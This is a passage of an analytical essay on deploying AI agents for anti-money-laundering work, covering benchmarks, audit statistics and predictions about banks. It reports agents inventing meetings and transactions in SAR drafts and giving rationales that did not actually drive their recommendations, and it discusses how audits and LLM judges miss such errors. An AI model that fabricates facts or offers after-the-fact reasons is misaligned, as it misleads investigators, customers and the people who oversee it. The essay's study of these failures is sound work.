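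In those three cases, over 85% of what the agent submitted was correct, but it stopped after retrieving less than 2.5% of the relevant transfers. A bank that asked it to trace a large network would receive a mostly accurate file about a tiny part of the scheme. The agent usually did much better on the small cases, which are closer in size to a grocer's account.

Some of the smaller cases went wrong in other ways. In one, the agent retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but submitted only six. Just one of those was correct, and it was the clue the agent had started with. In another, only 49 of the 648 transfers it submitted belonged to the case. Other omissions were defensible. In one case, the agent left out 193 relevant transfers it had seen, but 192 of them had a value of zero.

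The researchers also tested four OpenAI models on the largest theft, from the Bybit exchange. Each model's submissions were 87 to 95% correct, so a bank that checked only those submissions would have rated the models about equal. But Astra submitted 52% of the relevant transfers it had seen, while each of the others submitted less than 5%. As a result, Astra correctly identified roughly ten times as many transfers as the next best model.

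Fu and colleagues ran the main test once per case. They had no human investigators attempt it, so nobody knows whether a person would have done better in the same time. The answers used for scoring come from earlier researchers' tracing, which may be incomplete, so some of the agent's apparent errors may have been correct. The setting also differs from banking. On a public blockchain, an investigator can follow money through every account but often doesn't know who owns them. A bank knows who its customers are but can't follow their money once it moves to another bank.

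### Invented facts

A language model can make up a meeting, which a scoring model can't do even when it is wrong about a customer. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, asked older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, to draft SARs directly from case data. The drafts were reasonable for simple cases. In complicated ones, the models invented interactions and transactions, even when instructed not to add anything. Checking and correcting the drafts took all the time the models had saved.

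The researchers responded by dividing the work among several agents. One classifies the type of crime, and others examine matters such as payment patterns, risky countries and outside news. Another writes the draft, and one more compares it with the original records. An investigator then edits the result. This approach makes sense because a program can check an amount or a date against a record much more easily than it can judge a whole narrative.

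Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the system's drafts. This seems to be the only one of these studies that used a financial firm's own cases, and the paper does not describe the firm as a bank. The paper reports time savings of 61%, but nobody timed the work. The researchers took the investigators' average rating for efficiency, 3.06 out of 5, and divided it by five to get a percentage. Even if every investigator had given the lowest mark, 1 out of 5, this method would have produced a saving of 20%. The researchers calculated the 70% for completeness the same way, from a rating of 3.52.

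A model's accuracy doesn't show how often it invents an answer. Suppose a bank asks two models 100 questions about its case files, and each answers 70 correctly. On the other 30, one model gives 18 wrong answers and answers "I don't know" 12 times, while the other gives one wrong answer and answers "I don't know" 29 times. The second would be much safer in anti-money-laundering work, where the file often lacks the answer. Before choosing a model, a bank should test how it responds to questions the file can't answer.

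Giving the model evidence and adding checks reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. In the triage study, the language model alone cited nonexistent policy at a rate of 14% and got numbers or dates wrong at a rate of 11%. With retrieved evidence and all the checks, these rates fell to 2% and 3%. If the 3% figure is the share of rationales with an error, a bank that processes 100,000 alerts a year would still produce 3,000 rationales with a wrong number or date.

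The harm from an invented detail depends on whether it makes the customer look innocent or suspicious. If a grocer is laundering a drug dealer's cash and the agent falsely writes that he "explained that his insurer limits the cash in his safe," it has given him an excuse an honest customer might offer, and a reviewer would probably close the alert. An agent that invents a suspicious meeting may put it in a suspicious activity report, where the customer can't correct it. A checking program can catch both inventions if it requires a source for every claim, but it won't detect an important fact that the agent left out.

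### Reasons that did not drive the decision

A rationale can be accurate and still not explain the recommendation. Suppose the agent recommends a suspicious activity report on the dealer's grocer and cites how little stock he buys. If the bank deletes the stock records and runs the agent again, the agent should stop citing them and become less confident, or find other grounds. If it repeats the recommendation with equal confidence and new reasons, it may have based the decision on something else, such as the owner's nationality or the word "cash," and added the reasons afterwards.

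Torres and colleagues measured this by removing a critical piece of cited evidence and checking whether the model dropped the citation and adjusted its reasoning or decision in the expected direction. The language model alone did so in 39% of tests, compared with 57% with retrieved evidence and 76% with counterfactual checks. Even the best version failed about a quarter of the tests, yet 98% of its citations pointed to evidence that existed, so a reviewer who checked only that the cited records were real would have found almost nothing wrong.

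A failure on this test doesn't prove the reason was a pretense. The grocer's cash also leaves within a day for an unrelated company, which might justify a SAR without the stock records. In that case the model should keep its recommendation, so the test has to allow for other evidence. The test also depends on a judgment about what change to expect, which in this study came partly from a separate scoring program that could also be wrong.

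Human investigators give misleading reasons too, but an agent is easier to examine because a bank can delete a fact from its input and have it decide again, which is impossible with a person's memory. A bank could run this removal test on a few hundred alerts each month. It could also change only the customer's name or nationality and check whether the recommendation changed, which would reveal a form of bias that a well-written rationale can hide.

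### The same mistake in every case

Suppose a bank instructs its agent to close an alert if the activity is "consistent with the customer's line of business." If a dealer launders money through a grocery, the agent would close the alert because groceries normally deposit cash. It would do the same for launderers who use other shops, car washes or restaurants.

Starling's screening software also repeated one mistake for years, but the cause was a setting that an engineer could find and read. An agent's repeated mistake may come from how the model interprets an ordinary sentence. Each rationale will describe a different shop in different words, so 500 wrong closures with the same cause can look like 500 separate judgments. A reviewer who finds two of them in a sample should work out what they have in common and search the other closed alerts for the same pattern, instead of only correcting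 the two files.

A second agent won't necessarily catch the mistake. *Co-Investigator AI* relies partly on one to judge the drafts, which works for errors that can be found by checking the draft against the records. But a judge that runs on the same model or follows the same bad instruction will tend to approve the same wrong closures. A judge from another company, with instructions written by someone else, would be more independent.

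A new version of the model can also change how the agent treats every customer at once, even if the bank doesn't change the agent's instructions. The American guidance on validating models excludes agents, so each bank has to decide how much to retest after an update. One practical method is to keep a few hundred old cases with carefully checked answers and run them through the new version before putting it into use.

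Agents can also be inconsistent. In the main AMLBench test, Astra included 45% of the relevant Bybit transfers it had seen, compared with an average of 52% when the researchers ran the case three times. Such variation could give two grocers with identical accounts different outcomes, which a bank would struggle to explain to a supervisor. A bank could detect this inconsistency by running each alert several times and sending those with differing results to a person. Repeated runs would not reveal the bad instruction about lines of business, because the agent would follow it every time.

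## Does the banking record predict how agents will perform?

Repeated runs can show that an agent is inconsistent, but they can't show that it is right about a customer, which a bank seldom finds out. The argument that agents will fail much as older screening software did has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Bank screening went wrong mainly for four reasons. Banks rarely learn which customers were criminals. They face heavier penalties for missing a criminal than for reporting an honest customer. They limit the number of alerts that staff can review. And people who check software tend to overlook its mistakes.
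2. Banks are putting agents into the same institutions.
3. Agents do not remove these four causes.
4. Similar failures will therefore recur.

The argument applies even if agents are good at the work. An agent could be better than most investigators and still make a mistake that its bank takes years to notice.

### Whether the four causes explain the failures

Several of the worst failures began with something more ordinary than uncertainty about which customers are criminals. Starling had a wrong setting, UBS connected its software to a partial feed, and TD refused to pay for more monitoring.

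The premise does help explain why nobody corrected the mistake. If a bank stopped processing payroll deposits, thousands of customers would complain by the next morning. But when Starling checked customers against only about 1% of the sanctions list for five and a half years, no customer had a reason to object. The premise therefore explains more convincingly why failures lasted than why they started. It gives us reason to expect that banks will be slow to find agents' mistakes, but not that agents will make more of them.

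Two of the causes also seem to conflict, but together they can lead a bank to examine too few customers and report too many of those it examines. U.S. Bank capped its alerts even though missing a launderer can be expensive. A review costs money this year, while a fine for leaving the alert unread may never come. Once an investigator has opened the alert, the bank has suspicious facts in its own files, and filing a SAR is a cheap way to protect itself.

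### The comparison with medical diagnosis

If unknown outcomes are a large part of the problem, automated judgment should do better where people can check the answers. Medical diagnosis is a useful comparison because its answers can be checked, but it otherwise resembles an investigation. A doctor starts with a few facts, decides what to ask next and stops when the evidence seems strong enough.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system that requests information about a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On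 more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Microsoft's researchers could count the misses because they knew the expected diagnosis in every case. Nobody could run the same test on a bank's customers, because the correct answer isn't known for every customer.

The study is limited even as evidence about medicine, because Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians rather than teams of specialists, and a simulation can't show whether patients would recover sooner. The company plans a study at a Boston hospital to compare the system's assessments of patients with those of physicians. The complex cases also came from patients who had something to diagnose, while most bank alerts concern customers who have done nothing wrong, so a score of 83% on those cases is weak evidence about false alarms.

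The study changes too much at once to be a good test of the first premise. The simulated cases had known answers, but they also had no fines, backlog or tired reviewer approving the result, so we can't tell from the system's success which of these differences mattered most.

In other medical research, experienced radiologists did much worse when an AI system gave them a wrong suggestion. Having known answers to check against evidently doesn't stop people from deferring to software, but it lets a hospital detect the deference and measure the harm.

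Two cases within banking make a closer comparison. Bank of America used its unemployment-card filter for about eight months before a court barred the bank from considering the filter's results. The customers it wrongly turned away knew they had been turned away, and some sued. Starling's sanctions failure lasted about eight times as long. This difference fits the premise, but two cases prove very little, especially since the card filter harmed people through false alarms, while the sanctions software's failures were possible misses.

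### Tasks with answers that software can check

Known answers also help developers build better agents. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the result. It is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but when they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

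METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar difference. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

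When an agent reviews an AML alert, software can check whether it added up the grocer's deposits correctly or matched her address to the right company, but not whether she kept each deposit under $10,000 in order to avoid a currency report.

The bank may find bad work harder to spot than METR did. METR's staff could recognize a useless evaluation by reading it, but an experienced investigator may read a wrongly closed alert and see nothing wrong. That makes it hard to train an agent for this part of the job and to tell whether the training worked. It doesn't prove that agents do the job badly, and because reviewing alerts is more routine than designing research, they may be much better at it than METR's results on judgment suggest.

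Benchmarks can also overestimate what agents can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time with data from inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. A bank shouldn't assume that an agent that passes three-hour tests can handle a three-hour investigation.

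### Whether banks will have changed

The second premise would fail if institutions had better incentives by the time they adopted agents, and there are signs that those incentives are changing. Morrison Foerster reported that American regulators propose to concentrate on serious failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. Two Republican members of the House urged FinCEN in June to adopt a rule that would let banks use AI throughout their AML programs, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026). Banks might also reorganize to use agents well. In *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, the consultancy McKinsey advises them to redesign the whole process instead of automating one step at a time.

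Banks' use of AI so far looks more familiar. KPMG's *Mind the gaps*, based on interviews with 20 leaders of compliance operations, found that banks are adding AI to their existing systems, not replacing them. Executives often want a return through staff cuts, while many compliance leaders want the same staff to handle more work. U.S. Bank had much the same disagreement over its alert caps, and the executives won. KPMG sells services to banks struggling with AI, so it has some reason to emphasize their difficulties, but no obvious reason to invent this dispute.

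The proposed rules could reduce one of the four causes, the pressure to file defensive reports. But banks still wouldn't know which of their customers were criminals. In August 2026, FinCEN also removed a possible source of evidence by permanently ending the requirement for American companies to report their owners to it. An agent trying to find out who really owns a shop will have no such federal record to check.

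Organizations also change slowly. McKinsey estimates that getting staff to adopt a system like this takes about twice as long as building it, and Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's effects to be limited more by the pace of human and organizational change than by AI's capabilities. So the second premise is probably true for the next few years. It could become false if regulators began to reward banks for measuring what they miss.

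### If review became cheap enough to examine everyone

The third premise is open to a more serious objection, because a bank could lower its thresholds until it examined every customer if an agent made reviews almost free.

The bank with 1,000,000 accounts and 1,000 launderers shows how attractive this could be. Its monitoring software produced 20,780 alerts and flagged 800 of the launderers. Suppose that an agent instead reads every account at 50 cents each, for $500,000 a year. It passes on 90% of the launderers and 1% of the honest customers:

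> (90% × 1,000) + (1% × 999,000) = 900 + 9,990 = 10,890 cases for staff

The bank would find 100 more launderers and give its investigators about half as many cases. It would not cap alerts or leave those below a threshold unread. For a bank that wanted this result, limited capacity would mostly stop causing failures, so the third premise is too strong.

The calculation assumes that the bank's records contain enough information to distinguish 90% of launderers from honest customers. It also assumes that the agent catches that 90%, which the bank can't observe. If the agent caught only 60% of the launderers, it would pass on 10,590 cases instead of 10,890. No manager would notice a 3% difference, although the bank would be missing 400 launderers instead of 100.

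Banks might not use agents in this way. McKinsey reports productivity gains of 200 to 2,000%. If taken literally, these gains would let a department of 210 people do its present work with 10 to 70 people, or keep all 210 and do three to 21 times as much. The figures come from McKinsey's experience with clients, and it sells advice on such projects. McKinsey begins by citing an Interpol estimate that the financial industry detects only about 2% of criminal money, but it gives no figure for how much more the agents detect.

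KPMG's figures also don't measure how many criminals the banks missed. Interviewees told KPMG that agents removed 80 to 90% of false alerts in sanctions screening, and that software cut the time needed to prepare a case from 45 minutes to seconds. The sanctions figure is believable because Federal Reserve researchers measured a similar reduction in a controlled comparison.

Cheap review does less to address the other three causes. If anything, it worsens defensive reporting by making SARs easier to file. KPMG's interviewees described tools that already fill in 50 to 70% of SAR narratives.

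Agents could help somewhat with the problem of unknown outcomes. A bank can test an agent on solved crimes, as Fu and colleagues did with 24 cryptocurrency cases, or delete a piece of evidence and see whether the recommendation changes, as Torres and colleagues did. But solved crimes include only those that somebody detected, and an agent may accurately report its reasons for a wrong conclusion. A bank that ran these tests would know much more than most banks do now, but it still wouldn't know about laundering that nobody has discovered.

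Human checking is likely to get weaker. McKinsey expects one person to supervise 20 or more agents. If 20 agents each finished an alert every four minutes, the supervisor would get 300 results an hour and have 12 seconds to check each one. McKinsey recommends that people handle only the hardest cases, typically less than 15 to 20% of the total, and that banks check the quality of the rest by sampling. Banks would then rely heavily on those samples to learn about their agents' mistakes.

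### What an audit of closed alerts can prove

Suppose an agent closes 1,000,000 alerts in a year, and auditors examine 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors. The audit suggests that errors are uncommon, but it can't show that the agent made none, because the auditors didn't check the other 999,700 alerts.

If a fraction *p* of the closures were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of *n* would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

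> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The agent could therefore have wrongly closed about 10,000 alerts. When an audit of *n* cases finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, or 1% for 300 cases. To lower the bound to 0.1%, or 1,000 alerts, the auditors would have to examine about 3,000 cases and again find no errors.

All of this assumes that the auditors recognize an error when they see one. If they recognize only 30% of errors, the bound is more than three times as high:

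> highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (cases audited × share of errors that auditors recognize)

Because suspicious cases are rare, an agent with a 1% error rate can still miss a large share of them. Suppose the agent also forwarded 20,000 alerts that led to reports. If it wrongly closed another 10,000, it missed a third of the cases that should have been reported. The next table shows the same calculation for larger audits and less capable auditors.

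| Closures audited, with no error found | Errors that auditors recognize | Wrongly closed alerts, at most | Reportable alerts that the agent passed on, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | All | 10,000 | 67% |
| 3,000 | All | 1,000 | 95% |
| 300 | 30% | 33,000 | 38% |
| 3,000 | 30% | 3,300 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 1,000 | 95% |

Even the largest of these audits, 10,000 cases at an hour each, would occupy about six people for a year, which isn't many for a bank with a million alerts. It would be harder to find auditors who can recognize the errors. If they miss every invoice scheme because the invoices look normal, auditing a million cases won't reveal one. Planted errors would test them only on the kinds of laundering that the bank knows how to imitate.

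### Whether the failures would be as bad

Even if most of the causes remain, the failures might be smaller. Software repeats its mistakes, which makes them easier to trace. Suppose a bad instruction caused an agent to close 5,000 of the million alerts wrongly. A random sample of 300 would have a 78% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 3,000 would include about 15 on average. If the auditors recognized the error, the bank could correct the instruction and rerun the affected alerts, much as Starling rescreened its customers.

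A bank that audited its agents often and acted on the results could therefore end failures sooner than the banks in the enforcement orders did. Whether a bank would act on the results is uncertain. Merrill Lynch left its threshold unchanged for more than three years after tests had found reportable activity below it. Similar failures will probably recur at banks that treat agents mainly as a way to save money, but this is much less certain at banks that spend part of the savings on audits.

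Agents could repeat the industry's typical failures and still miss fewer launderers than rules and overworked reviewers do, so the conclusion is not an argument for keeping the old systems. Only a side-by-side trial would show whether agents miss fewer.

### Five predictions

If the argument is right, the following should happen by the end of 2028.

1. **Banks will publish time savings long before they publish recall.** The test is a count of public case studies. The prediction is false if as many large banks have released miss rates from blind audits as have released time savings. It is a fairly safe prediction, since the early announcements already follow this pattern.

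2. **Savings will go to staff cuts before lower thresholds.** A regulator could compare each bank's compliance headcount, alert thresholds and number of customers examined in the two years before and after it adopted agents. If most banks kept their staff and examined many more customers, limited capacity was a weaker cause than the argument assumes, or agents removed it.

3. **Banks that use agents to draft SARs will file more of them, without a matching rise in useful ones.** FinCEN could compare the growth in filings at these banks with the growth at similar banks that don't use agents. It would also need to know which reports helped an investigation, and American agencies do not yet keep good records of that.

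4. **Reviewers will catch fewer of an agent's mistakes after a year than they did in the first month.** The bank would have to plant errors of equal difficulty throughout the year. Its ordinary records won't do, because a falling number of corrections might only mean that the agent had improved.

5. **Agents will improve sanctions screening more than they improve the detection of laundering.** Documents can usually settle whether a customer is the person on a list, but not what he intended. A bank could plant listed names and imitation laundering schemes, and compare how many of each it missed before and after it introduced the agent. Equal improvement would suggest that it matters less than the argument assumes whether anyone can check the answer.

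The prediction about staff is the least certain of the five. Many of the compliance leaders KPMG interviewed want to handle more work with the people they have, and a regulator that asked about thresholds would strengthen their position. One of them insisted that a computer "cannot be the last actor on an audit log" for a SAR decision. American law has no such general rule, but if enough banks believe the claim, they will keep more people than the technology requires.

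### Other kinds of compliance work

How far the banking record applies elsewhere depends mostly on whether anyone discovers missed cases and how much a false alarm burdens the organization that raises it.

| Work | How a miss comes to light | What a false alarm costs the organization |
|---|---|---|
| AML monitoring | Rarely does, unless police or another bank find the customer | Little, if it only files a report |
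| Export control | Sometimes, when goods turn up with a forbidden user | A delayed or lost sale |
| Moderation of public posts | Often, because other users see the post and complain | An angry user, who may appeal |
| Computer security alerts | Often, once an attack causes damage | An analyst's time |

Export control is the closest case to banking. A manufacturer that sells machine tools to a distributor abroad has to judge who will finally use them, and that user may be two resales away in another country. An agent that approves such orders could be wrong for years, as a bank's agent could. But the record on defensive reporting doesn't carry over well. A bank can file a SAR and keep the customer, while an exporter that refuses a suspicious order loses the sale, so it has more reason to explain away its doubts than to exaggerate them.

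Content moderation differs more from bank screening. The offending material is usually the post itself, so a platform can draw a random sample of posts, have people read them and estimate how many violations its software missed. Readers may disagree about whether a joke is hateful, but they can see what they are judging. The findings about tired reviewers and fixed staff budgets should still apply, because moderators also face long queues and see a machine's recommendation. In private messages that few people see, missed violations are almost as hard to count as they are in a bank.

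Security teams have an advantage over banks because they can attack their own systems and check whether anyone notices. Researchers are also building agents to review security alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one agent forms an explanation of an alert, another challenges it from a separate context, and a third decides the case or sends it back for more evidence. A bank could copy this design, and it might well catch careless reasoning, but the bank would have fewer ways to check whether the final decision was right.

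The banking record is of little help in predicting how agents will perform where somebody soon depends on the result and can tell if it is wrong. If an agent miscalculates import duty, the customs office or the customer will point out the error, and if it writes faulty software, the software will fail its tests. Agents may do such work badly too, but their employers will find out without a regulator's investigation.
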